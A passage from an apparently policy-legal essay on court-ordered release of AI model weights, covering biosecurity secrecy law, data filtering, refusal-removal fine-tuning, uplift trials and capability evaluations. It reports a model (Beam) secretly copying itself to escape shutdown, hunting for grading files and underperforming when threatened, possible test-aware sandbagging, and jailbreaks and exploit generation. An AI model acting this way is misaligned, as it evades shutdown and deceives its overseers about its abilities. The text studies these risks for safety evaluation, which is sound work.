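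Later proposals take the same middle course. *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern* recommends "practical, proportionate measures rather than blanket restrictions". It proposes that publishers, funders and security agencies agree in advance on when to redact or delay a paper, and that sensitive datasets be held in archives that record who viewed which data. Agreed criteria would have helped in 2012, when the advisory board had none. The framework still depends on the researcher, the journal and the funder all cooperating.

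### Records the government holds

The US Freedom of Information Act gives the public a right to federal records, with nine exemptions. Agency staff first decide what to withhold, and a requester who disagrees can take the agency to court, where it must justify its refusal. One exemption covers information that officials have classified to protect national security, as HHS's *FOIA Exemptions & Exclusions* explains.

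The Freedom of Information Act does not cover a model that a company keeps to itself. In *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), the Supreme Court held that even research data produced with federal money were not agency records while the grantee kept them. If a developer gave the government a copy of its weights for testing, the exemption for trade secrets would probably apply, provided the company had kept them confidential, which courts do check. The Department of Justice's *Animal Legal Def. Fund v. FDA* describes a 2020 ruling that sent a dispute about egg producers back to the trial court, partly because there was too little evidence of what each company had done to keep its information secret. The exemption applies regardless of how dangerous the model is.

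Congress wrote an exemption for dangerous pathogens after someone mailed anthrax to journalists and politicians in 2001 and killed five people. The Bioterrorism Act of 2002 required laboratories to register if they held any of the germs and toxins on an official list. *Enhanced control of dangerous biological agents and toxins*, a section of the U.S. Code, bars the government from releasing certain records in answer to a freedom-of-information request. These are registration and transfer papers, the national database, a site's security measures, and reports of theft, loss or accidental release. Officials may also remove a laboratory's identity and what it held from an inspection report, but only if the agency determines that disclosure would endanger the public. The health, justice, agriculture and transport departments apply these rules, along with other agencies that handle the same records.

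The exemption protects information about who holds which germ, where they keep it, and how they secure it. It doesn't cover what scientists have learned about the germ, so it would not have covered the mutations in Fouchier's paper. It expressly leaves any existing duty to disclose such findings unchanged. It also doesn't authorize an agency to withhold anything under other federal laws, so an official resisting disclosure in an ordinary lawsuit would need a different argument.

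By contrast, American law has since 1946 kept information about nuclear weapons secret until officials declassify it. The Department of Justice's *Statutes Found to Qualify Under Exemption 3 of the FOIA* (2026) lists the secrecy laws that courts have accepted as grounds for refusing a freedom-of-information request. The list includes the nuclear and pathogen rules but no law about AI models. Congress could pass one, but the law would have to cite the freedom-of-information exemption by its paragraph number. A *Statutory Appendix* filed at the Supreme Court reproduces this requirement, which applies to newer secrecy laws.

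The leading case on the pathogen exemption began after CDC inspectors found safety and security violations at a University of Hawai'i laboratory in 2014. The Civil Beat Law Center, a local watchdog, asked for the inspection report and a warning letter, and the CDC refused. After Civil Beat sued, the CDC released copies with the violations and the university's name blacked out, although the university advertised the laboratory's location on its own website.

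In *Civil Beat Law Ctr. v. CDC* (2019), Judge Marsha Berzon wrote for the appeal court that an agency must judge the danger case by case and that the CDC had not justified hiding a name that everybody knew. According to the Department of Justice's *Civil Beat Law Ctr. for the Public Interest v. CDC*, the ruling also requires the government to give reasons tailored to the request, not "boilerplate or conclusory statements".

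The court never ruled on the violations themselves, which were the more sensitive part. While the appeal was pending, the CDC discovered that it had mistakenly sent an unredacted copy of the letter to somebody else in 2015. Because of that mistake, it gave Civil Beat the same information, which left the court with nothing to decide after years of litigation over secrecy.

### Evo 2 and the missing viruses

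The two fields overlap in biological AI models, whose developers are mostly scientists who want to publish their models' weights. Evo 2, one of the best known, learned from DNA sequences much as a chatbot learns from text, and it can predict the effect of a genetic change or write new sequences. Its developers released the weights but left viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of living things that includes animals and plants, out of the training data. They did not want an open model to spread the ability to design viruses that harm people.

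A model whose developers left out dangerous material is the closest equivalent to a redacted paper, but someone who downloads the model may be able to put that material back.

In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) trained Evo 2 further on public genomes of human viruses. They then tested how well it predicted which mutations would help the virus that causes COVID-19 escape antibodies. The model had not been trained on that virus. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect predictor scores 1, the original model did no better than guessing and the altered one scored 0.59. The extra training had restored some ability, but anyone could already get better predictions from EVEscape, a specialised tool that scored 0.8. The team did not test whether the altered model could write new virus sequences, which would matter more.

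*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) examines how far the restored ability spreads. After a little training on a virus's close relatives, Evo 2 could predict that virus's genome about as well as it predicted ordinary DNA. Training on more distant relatives produced a much smaller gain, and in one of two trials the gain was not significant. The original model also already contained some information about the effects of mutations, which the researchers could read out without retraining it.

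Neither team knew how good Evo 2 would have been if its developers had included the viruses. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, solved this by training their own protein models at several sizes, with and without viral proteins in the training data. The filter worked roughly as intended. As model size increased, the filtered models improved almost as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting mutations in non-viral proteins, but only about 36% as much at predicting them in viral proteins.

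Then the researchers gave the filtered models the missing data. The lost performance came back almost completely, and even for the largest model this took less than $80 of rented computing. The cost rose with the size of the model, so it might become an obstacle for much larger ones.

The $80 figure leaves out the work of finding suitable data, although most of the data for these models is public. The tests measured how well a model predicts properties of viral proteins, and nobody yet knows how to convert that into a probability of harm. Most of the measured loss in performance came from one family of viruses, so the filter may have weakened the model's predictions about other viruses less than the averages suggest. Despite these limits, a judge should not accept "we left out the dangerous data" as proof that a biological model is safe to publish.

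Lack of skill also limits misuse, but this barrier is shrinking. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that general-purpose AI can now help people remove the safeguards from biological models, and that leaving data out of training slows or deters misusers but doesn't block them. If that is right, a biological model's published weights become more dangerous each time somebody releases a better programming assistant.

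Black and colleagues left out some details of their methods and share their code only on request, while Maiwald and colleagues kept their models, filtered data and retraining code private. Biologists made much the same choices about the botulinum toxin.

### Controlling the data instead

If people can restore a missing ability with the right data, one response is to make the data harder to get. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels. Level 0 covers the vast majority of biological data and has no restrictions. Level 1 covers general sequences and structures of viruses that infect eukaryotes. Levels 2 and 3 cover data that connect viruses to properties such as which species they infect and how easily they spread. Level 4 covers data on changes that would make a potential pandemic virus more dangerous than its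 natural form.

The most sensitive data would stay in secure computing environments, where approved researchers bring their code to the data and only checked results leave. Researchers could train a model there but could not remove its weights if it had learned from high-hazard data. A court that ordered the release of such a model would also undo the control on the data.

Bloomfield and colleagues aim the controls at newly created data, since nobody can withdraw what is already public. That limits what the scheme could do about the tests on Evo 2, which used public genomes. Bloomfield and colleagues also admit that their ranking rests on the assumption that data about what a virus does are more dangerous than plain sequences, and they acknowledge that some models manage with sequences alone. Results from Maiwald and colleagues modestly support controlling data, because their models mostly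 needed data from a virus family to perform well on it.

The scheme could also make it safer to publish models, because filtered weights are less of a risk if a misuser cannot get the data needed to restore the filtered ability. This suggests that the danger of a model's weights depends partly on what else a recipient would need and how hard it is to obtain.

*Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science*, proposes a framework for controls on biological data. Bloomfield and colleagues say more than 100 researchers endorsed controls on data at an anniversary meeting of the Asilomar conference on biological safety. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reports that the researchers endorsed the framework itself, and contrasts this with the White House's plan to train AI on huge scientific datasets. Co-author Michael Imperiale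 was on the advisory board in 2012 when officials said restricted sharing would not be possible.

*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), a companion proposal from the American non-profit NTI, covers the models themselves. It would match access to the tool's risk and the user's legitimacy, and someone would have to verify the user's identity. The proposal is still mostly a plan. A month after it appeared, Yassif wrote that NTI had yet to define the risk tiers and would work with partners on a platform to show how such access could work.

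The best objection to the data levels is that they could have slowed the response to COVID-19. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) points out that much early research on the new coronavirus, such as studies of how mutations affected how tightly it bound to human cells, might have counted as restricted. Vaccine designers needed those results quickly. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant, continuing outbreak, but someone has to declare that an outbreak qualifies, and officials are least sure in the first weeks. The 2002 Act also lets the health secretary exempt a person from its rules for 30 days in an emergency and extend the exemption once. Such an exception needs a named official who can act the same day.

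### Where the comparison holds

A reader of the H5N1 papers still needed a secure laboratory and years of training in virology to make the virus. Someone who downloads Evo 2 faces similar obstacles, because the model supplies a score or a sequence, and the user has to know what to ask for and then do the laboratory work. A general-purpose model can help with more of the process by explaining a method, answering follow-up questions and suggesting why an attempt failed. An attack on a computer network requires no laboratory work. The difficulty of the remaining steps therefore offers some protection with a specialised biological model, less with a chatbot that knows biology, and very little with a model that is good at hacking.

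Model weights also differ from a dangerous paper in how many people can use them. Few laboratories could have repeated the ferret experiments, whereas a capable open model attracts a very large number of users, nearly all of them harmless. Having more users increases both the public benefit and the chance that one of them means harm. Experts at IBBIS, the non-profit that holds the AI toxin data, couldn't read an application from everyone who might want a general-purpose model. Managed access therefore suits a court only if the court can name a fairly small group that needs the weights.

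Partial publication works much worse for weights than for papers. Barash and Arnon could leave one gene sequence out of their papers and still tell doctors about the toxin. Nobody can remove information about viruses from a finished model with the same confidence, and developers can leave out the data only before training. Maiwald and colleagues describe a newer technique that concentrates a dangerous ability in one part of the model during training, so that the developer can remove that part and give the full version only to trusted users, but this also has to be planned in advance. A judge who wants a redacted version of an existing model would probably have to order the company to train another one.

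A developer can cut off people who use a hosted model, but once a scientist has read a method in a paper, nobody can take that knowledge back. The failure to arrange restricted access in 2012 is therefore weak evidence that restricted access to a model is impractical.

Model weights most resemble a dangerous paper in that neither can be recalled once it is out, and the CDC's stray letter shows how little it takes for that to happen. Biologists responded by trying to review the danger before the work is finished, but a court order usually comes too late for such a review.

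How soon others would find the same thing matters in both fields, and in AI it tends to be sooner. The main secret in the horsepox work was that the virus could be synthesized. With AI there is often no such secret, because the developer has already announced the model and put it on sale, so rivals know what to aim for. Maiwald and colleagues expect open-weight models to keep spreading the dual-use abilities of leading models within a few months, unless safeguards improve. A few months may be enough to repair a lot of software, but is rarely enough to develop a vaccine. That delay can therefore justify withholding a model that finds software flaws, but it does little to justify withholding one that helps with viruses, unless officials can use the time for something else, such as better screening of DNA orders.

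Model weights differ most from a dangerous paper in who gains from secrecy. Scientists build their careers on publishing, so Barash and Arnon made a sacrifice when they held back their sequence, which made their concern easier to believe. A company gives up nothing by keeping its weights secret, so its warning that the model is too dangerous to publish is weaker evidence, even when it is true. A claimant who competes with the company has just as strong a reason to call the model harmless.

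Freedom-of-information law is more useful here than the history of biology, because judges have spent decades testing claims that disclosure would be dangerous. They make the party that wants secrecy give specific reasons, and they can read the disputed material in private. When someone challenges a refusal to let them handle a listed germ, the 2002 Act allows the judge to consider sensitive documents without showing them to the challenger, and to let the government provide a summary instead. A court could examine test results on a model in the same way.

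A court that uses the procedure for model weights should not also adopt the strong presumption in favour of disclosure. Congress created that presumption so that citizens could monitor their government, and in *Civil Beat* the public had an obvious interest in knowing that a laboratory in Honolulu had broken safety rules. A company's model is not a government record. The public may have a claim to it because of a broken promise or some other wrong, but a judge who starts by presuming that the weights should be public has not considered what they can do.

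## Testing what the model could help people do

Because both sides in a fight over a release order have reasons to misstate the danger, a court needs tests on the model itself. Before it orders a release, it should have the results of these six:

1. Tests of what the model can do in biology, chemistry, cyberattack, autonomous action and AI research once somebody has removed its refusals.
2. The same tests after a skilled team has fine-tuned the model for each subject and given it good tools and many attempts.
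3. A trial that compares people who attempt a realistic task with the model against people who attempt it without.
4. The same tests on the best models that anyone can already download.
5. A serious attempt to restore whatever the developer says it left out of the training data.
6. A search for signs that the model recognised the tests or held back.

The testers should write down in advance which attackers they are worried about. Zhang proposes describing an attacker by technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, equipment, money and time. These details matter because a model that is no use to a student with a month to spare might help a funded group with three years. Otherwise, a party to a lawsuit will prefer whichever attacker produces the result it wants. The testers also have to guard the altered model at least as carefully as the original, because it is more dangerous.

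### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Before OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker who could not build such a model from scratch but had skilled engineers, specialist data and at least a million dollars for computing. They then acted as that attacker, using OpenAI's training tools.

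The researchers first trained the model to stop refusing. Its refusal rate on unsafe requests fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities. They then trained one version further on biology, with access to a web browser, and another on hacking contests.

One of the researchers' biology tests asks for long written answers about the stages of making a biological weapon. The ordinary model scored zero because it refused to answer. The altered model scored above 20%, the researchers' rough estimate for human experts. A court that saw only the ordinary model's score might have concluded that the model could not answer the questions.

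The researchers compared the altered gpt-oss with o3, a leading OpenAI model of the time, whose refusals they had also removed. It scored one point higher than o3 on one of the four in-house biology tests and lower on the other three. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. On four tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model.

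The hacking version barely improved. Its gain on professional-level contests was within the margin of error, and no model in the study could break into the simulated company networks without hints. The ordinary model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. It failed mostly for general reasons, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up on a promising approach. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve three-quarters of them.

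OpenAI uses the label "High" for a model that could give novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI's internal safety group reviewed the results and concluded that even the fine-tuned versions did not reach High in biology or cyberattack. OpenAI then published the ordinary model and withheld the fine-tuned versions.

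This is the best public example of the test a court needs, but it has gaps. The researchers had little specialist training data and gave the model fairly simple tools. They didn't try to put back the dangerous documents OpenAI had filtered out. They also left out AI research, saying gpt-oss was nowhere near the High level there. Because they fine-tuned only their own model, they probably overstated its lead over rival open models, as they acknowledge.

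OpenAI wanted to publish gpt-oss, so it had a reason to find the model safe. A developer resisting a court order has a reason to find its model dangerous, and might fine-tune it unusually hard to get that result. In either case, the court needs outsiders to repeat the fine-tuning and testing.

Few developers go this far even when they choose to publish. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) accompanied the November release of Beam, the company's first open-weight model, and has about forty pages on safety. The company ran its biology and cyberattack tests with Beam's refusals in place, and the report describes no version fine-tuned for harm. Its main safety result is that Beam declined or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests in conversation. That result is useful to a business choosing a chatbot, but it is weak evidence of what a hostile recipient could do.

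### Do built-in protections survive?

OpenAI's near-zero refusal rate shows that trained refusals don't hold up. Filtering the training data can hold up better, depending largely on how thoroughly the developer does it.

OpenAI did some of this with gpt-oss, filtering out hazardous biosecurity content and roughly halving several biology datasets. To see whether the halving mattered, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability trained on the full datasets. With refusals removed from both, the models did about equally well in biology, so the halved datasets evidently still contained enough to learn from.

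More thorough filtering has had better results. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues removed text about biological threats from the training data, then trained several language models from scratch. The filtered models resisted fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens, or word fragments, of such text, far more than earlier protections had withstood. But they could still use dangerous information when somebody supplied it alongside the question, as a search tool would. They were also small, with about seven billion weights each, compared with Beam's 501 billion.

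It cost less than $80 to restore the ability that filtering had removed from Maiwald and colleagues' protein models, and Evo 2 also regained some of the ability it had lost. Filtering therefore seems to protect a chatbot better than a specialised biological model, though nobody has shown how well it works on a chatbot as large as the leading ones.

Other researchers have tried to train models to resist later tampering. Xiangyu Qi, Boyi Wei and colleagues re-examined two such methods in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). Both methods had looked durable in their inventors' tests but failed after small changes to the set-up. No good public evidence shows that any built-in protection can withstand a patient, well-funded team, so a court should treat such protections as a delay of unknown length.

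### Written tests in biology

Jasper Götting and colleagues introduced the Virology Capabilities Test in 2025. Its questions cover how to carry out laboratory methods with viruses and what to do when an experiment goes wrong. Each question lists several statements, and the model gets credit only if it picks all the correct ones and no others. Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, with access to the internet. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%, and METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reports that o3 beat 94% of the experts.

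By November 2026 open-weight models had passed that mark, at least on a version of the test that is easier to run. Reflection AI gave 13 open models the 107 questions in the latest edition that don't need pictures. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored 56.4% and Beam scored 52%, compared with 21.1% for experts. On a companion test about human pathogens, Beam scored highest of the 13 models, which all scored between 48.3% and 61%, while SecureBio's reference score for experts is 31%.

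These results no longer distinguish one model from another very well. A witness might tell a judge that a model "outperforms virologists," but the same is true of most of the capable models that people can already download.

The tests also leave out most of what somebody would have to do. A virologist wrote each question, so it uses the right technical terms and includes the relevant facts. Beginners would have to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it, and judge whether the answer makes sense. Then they would have to do the lab work themselves, keeping cells alive and free of contamination for weeks.

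### Eight weeks in a laboratory

In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site tested this with 153 people who had almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). The researchers randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with the safety filters switched off. The participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory and were taught only safety and how to use AI. Together, their tasks resembled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence, but with a harmless virus.

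Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the other group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting people's chances of success to about a quarter or more than doubling them.

The researchers then combined the evidence from all five tasks, an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further before failing, with a higher completion rate than the internet group on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Their advantage was clear only in growing cells, and only among participants who attended nearly every session. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes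 the overall pattern as a positive trend.

The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn novices into competent virologists in eight weeks, but much weaker evidence that they gave no help. The researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish, but so few did that the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

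Hong and colleagues suggest that models which beat experts on paper helped so little because novices could not recognise wrong answers or ask the right follow-up questions, and because some skills are easier to learn by watching. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource.

A later analysis, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, puts more of the blame on the models. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans re-examined the participants' notebooks and chat records for SecureBio and RAND, a research institute. In one task, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a list before assembling them. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right pieces, but many had ordered several pieces and then used the wrong ones, often on the model's advice. Only 29 people made their final attempt with the right pieces and the right method. Of those,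 12 (41%) succeeded, which makes the manual work look less difficult. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes.

The 41% figure may overstate what novices can do, since those who chose the right pieces may also have been the more careful workers. SecureBio also designs tests for AI biology risks and has long argued that the danger is serious. In October 2026, its scientists wrote in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. Even so, the new analysis draws on the participants' own notebooks, and it weakens the most reassuring interpretation of the trial.

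Participants in the trial worked in a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain the materials, which made their task easier than it would be in real life. But the trial was also harder in some ways, because a determined group could take longer than eight weeks and recruit someone with training. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) points out that biology graduates may well gain more from a model than beginners, because they can ask better questions and check the answers.

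Forecasts in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* give some idea of how much uplift should worry a court. The forecasters would expect a human-caused outbreak to be about twice as likely if a repeat of the wet lab trial found that AI made novices five times as successful.

### Uplift on paper

AI helps much more when the whole task takes place on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes 57 novices who worked through eight sets of biology problems. Ten, with backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy, answered written questions over two months. The other 47 could program and did longer computing tasks. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The models working alone did better than the novices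 using them.

Experts also benefit from using models. In a trial of 33 biologists with doctorates, reported by Anthropic in 2026, those using its models scored 0.64 out of 1 on plans for a catastrophic biological scenario, while those with only the internet scored 0.37. Graders did not think even the best plan was fully workable.

Reflection AI's own trial of Beam shows how a small study can mislead. The company gave 20 people without scientific training five hours to write a plan for recreating the 1918 flu virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. The Beam group averaged 0.4 points and the Kimi group 6.6, but 17 of the 20 participants scored zero and one Kimi user scored 56. Reflection AI concluded that neither model gives novices material help.

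The trial can't support that conclusion, because nobody in it worked without a model. Reflection AI also doesn't mention removing Beam's refusals before the trial, so Beam's low score may partly reflect a safeguard that a recipient could remove. The outlier also deserves more weight than it gets in an average, because most people who try to misuse a model will fail and a court should care about the few who might not.

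The same caution applies to companies' figures for successive models. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists uplift of 2.53 times for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times for the smaller Sonnet 4. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) warns that such figures come from small samples without confidence intervals, so an apparent rise or fall between models may be noise.

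### Breaking into computers

A model's skill at cyberattacks is easier to test than its skill in biology because the test can use real computers and the tools that attackers use. The usual exercise is a capture-the-flag challenge, in which the model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Graders only have to check whether the model found the text, rather than judge a written answer.

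Reflection AI ran Beam and other models on 50 unpublished challenges from Irregular, a security-testing company. The two best models solved 31. The models solved most of the easy challenges and around half to two-thirds of the medium ones, but at most six of the 14 hard ones. Only one model solved the single expert-level challenge. Reflection AI concluded that Beam is a capable assistant for routine attacks but can't carry out a difficult intrusion from start to finish.

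In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, had completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in three of its ten attempts. Less than a year earlier, every model in OpenAI's gpt-oss study had failed in attacks on much simpler networks. The simulation had no defenders, so it does not show that Mythos could defeat a well-run security team. But Anthropic's partners have also used Mythos to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in real software.

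Anthropic kept Mythos off general sale because of these abilities, and Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks. OpenAI was less restrictive in February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. It sold the model but limited some sensitive uses to customers who had verified their identity. OpenAI acted as a precaution, without definite proof that the model had reached High.

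Contests alone are therefore a poor basis for an order. A court should also ask for a supervised test on real software, using flaws the testers know about but have not made public. It should also hear from people who maintain widely used software.

### Acting alone, and doing AI research

Autonomy tests check whether a model will do things its operator has forbidden. In Reflection AI's version, another AI model simulates a realistic job and gives the tested model a chance to escape a control that the job doesn't require it to touch. The company ran 320 of these exercises per model, covering attempts to resist shutdown, keep running without permission, rig an evaluation or weaken human oversight.

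Beam never resisted shutdown or weakened oversight. In one scenario, though, it learned that its operators would shut it down permanently before it could finish its work. It began copying itself to an outside workspace so that the copy could finish, and did not tell anyone. In its written reasoning, it usually acknowledged that this was against the rules. This happened in about 30% of the exercises on unauthorised running, all from that scenario, so it was probably the usual outcome there.

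Reflection AI rated the overall risk as Limited, partly because Beam's apparent goal was to complete the task rather than to survive. That is a fair reading of its goal, but the copy would exist either way. Several other models scored zero on the same scenario only because they did not detect that the shutdown would interrupt their work. A less capable model can therefore score better on this test than a more capable one without being safer.

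These exercises measure what a model tends to do, not whether it could succeed against real security. Reflection AI has also had Beam run a vending business in its New York office, with spending limits and human approval for bank transfers. This test is more realistic, but a stranger who downloads the weights would not have to keep those controls.

Tests of AI research ability measure how well a model can improve other models. METR's RE-Bench, from 2024, compares models with human experts given the same time on seven research-engineering problems. The best models of that year were well ahead of the experts after two hours but well behind after 32. Such tests have clear scores and last about a day, whereas real research involves choosing the question and working on it for months without a score. A court would probably learn more from a company's records of how much its own staff rely on the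 model, which it can order the company to produce.

This ability would matter most to recipients with a lot of computing power, such as rival companies and governments. A court that considers only lone criminals may overlook it.

### Why a low score may be wrong

Testers sometimes fail to measure everything a model can do. In Reflection AI's biology tests, some models copied a stray dollar sign from the instructions into their answers, and the scoring program would have marked correct answers as missing if nobody had noticed. In the cyberattack tests, Beam solved only nine of the 14 easy challenges but the second-highest number of hard ones, so it probably failed some easy ones for reasons other than lack of skill. Reflection AI admits that better supporting software could raise the score significantly.

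An average score can also understate what a model can do. On a test of whether a model could disguise a dangerous DNA order from screening software, Beam averaged 27.9%, but its best of three attempts averaged 51.6%. Anyone who has the weights can try as many times as they like, so a court should ask for the best result as well as the average.

A score also gets out of date, because people will build better tools around a published model and find better ways to fine-tune it. The court should ask the testers how much the score rose as they put in more effort. If it was still rising when they stopped, the model can score higher than they measured.

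The most awkward problem is that a model may recognise a test. Bengio and colleagues report that this has become more common and could let dangerous abilities go undetected. During one biology task, Beam searched its computer for files that might contain the grading rules or expected answers, but found nothing useful. Reflection AI also told models that they would be deleted for having advanced knowledge, and Beam then gave enough wrong answers for the company to study the effect. A second model reading Beam's reasoning could usually spot this, but Reflection AI acknowledges that a model may recognise a test without writing anything about it.

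The uplift from Anthropic's models had been rising, but it fell with Claude Opus 4.6. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* suggests that the model may have recognised that it was in a trial and underperformed, though chance could explain the drop equally well.

Fine-tuning partly addresses the problem of hidden abilities. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Ryan Greenblatt, Fabien Roger and colleagues trained models to hide abilities and found that fine-tuning on a few good examples was often enough to restore them. This is another reason to insist on testing a fine-tuned version, even if the court doubts that any criminal would bother to fine-tune the model.

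### Where developers draw the line

Large AI companies set their capability levels in published safety frameworks. They revise these documents often, so a court should ask for the version in force. The table gives the main thresholds from OpenAI's framework of April 2025, Anthropic's of May 2025 and Google DeepMind's of September 2025.

| Subject | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
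| Biology, first level | Meaningful help for novices in creating known threats | Significant help for people with basic technical training in making and using weapons | Help for people with low to medium resources that adds severe expected harm |
| Biology, second level | Enables experts to create highly dangerous new threats | Substantial help for moderately resourced state programmes | None |
| Cyberattack | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating them against reasonably well-defended targets | No formal threshold | Help with high-impact attacks that adds severe expected harm |
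| AI research | Like giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic | Speeds up AI progress substantially compared with the past |

The three agree fairly closely on the first biology level, which concerns people without specialist training. They agree less about cyberattacks, and Anthropic later withheld Mythos over a danger for which its 2025 framework had set no formal threshold. The thresholds in the table use words such as "meaningful", "significant" and "substantial" instead of test scores, so the company has to judge when a model has crossed the line. A court that used this wording would have to make the same judgment.

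The companies also use different baselines. OpenAI's biology threshold compares a model with the tools available in 2021. Reflection AI compares Beam with other open-weight models, and rates a model as Limited if it adds nothing material beyond them. Beam could have the highest score of 13 models on the human-pathogen test and still be Limited, because the others were close behind. A model could therefore be High under one framework and Limited under the other, even if both companies agreed on what it can do.

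A company may still sell access to a model above its threshold, relying on the safeguards of its hosted service. That decision is not evidence that publishing the weights would be safe.

Tests may also fail to show whether a model has crossed the threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state weapons programmes. According to Zhang, the company warned that getting a clear answer might soon be "difficult or impossible".

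## Working out what a release would add to existing risk

A test score shows what a model can do, but a court also needs to know how much of that people can do already. The usual method for working out the difference, the marginal risk, comes from Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They adapted it from the way computer-security teams analyse threats, and it has six steps:

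1. Name the threat: who would misuse the model, with what resources, and how.
2. Describe the risk that exists without the release.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that the release would add to the risk, given those defences.
5. Ask how easily defenders could deal with the addition.
6. State the assumptions and what remains uncertain.

Kapoor and colleagues were writing about open models in general, so for a single model, the existing risk in step 2 has to include the open models people can already download. A court can also use the method to compare release with keeping the model on a hosted service. It will need that comparison because the developer is usually selling access already. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming the hosted service is safe, since its filters can fail too.

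They checked seven published studies of misuse against the six steps and found the analysis incomplete in six. The dangers might still have been real, but those studies had not shown that open models made them worse. They admit that the method doesn't weigh the added risk against the benefits of a release and can't cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

### A software attack

In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues applied the method to software that finds security flaws automatically. Attackers and defenders had long had free tools for this, and there was no evidence that criminals had successfully used open models for it, so the added risk looked low. That conclusion depended on defenders continuing to have better access to the best tools. Applying the same method in December 2026 gives a different result.

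Suppose the threat is a small criminal group that wants to steal passwords from users of the Firefox browser. Researchers at Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, played this part using GLM-5.3. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how they gave the model security fixes that Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had published in its code but not yet sent to users. The model identified the flaws and built a web page that could read a file from any visitor's computer. It succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, although the whole project cost more than $100,000.

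That is part of the existing risk, and GLM-5.3's safeguards do little to reduce it. They never interrupted these experiments, and Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past them in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. A newly published model that could do the same for $800 would add very little to the existing risk.

The browsers' existing defences are more of an obstacle. To get through the layers of protection in the most recent versions of Firefox, GLM-5.3 had to combine a flaw from the published fixes with one that nobody had made public. It failed against Google's Chrome, although the researchers spent around $100,000 on that attempt too. A court would therefore learn more from a test on Chrome than from another on Firefox. If the model in the lawsuit can break into Chrome and the best open models can't, releasing it would add a large and specific risk.

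Defenders can respond. Mozilla fixed the unpublished flaw on 27 October. Ament and colleagues advise software makers to keep fixes private until they are ready to ship, and to ship them faster. Firefox and Chrome now send out updates every week, but GLM-5.3's fastest attack took only 12 hours.

The main uncertainty is how often a working attack leads to harm. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, notes that the attacker would also have to get people to visit the page. The 2024 assumption that defenders have better tools than attackers is also in doubt, and it would fail completely on the day a court published the leading model.

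### A biological attack

Suppose a biology graduate with access to a laboratory and a year to spare wants to make a known pandemic virus. In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues noted that open models could give accurate information about such viruses, but that the same information was on the internet. Two studies had found that models did not significantly improve people's access to it, and access to information may not have been the main obstacle.

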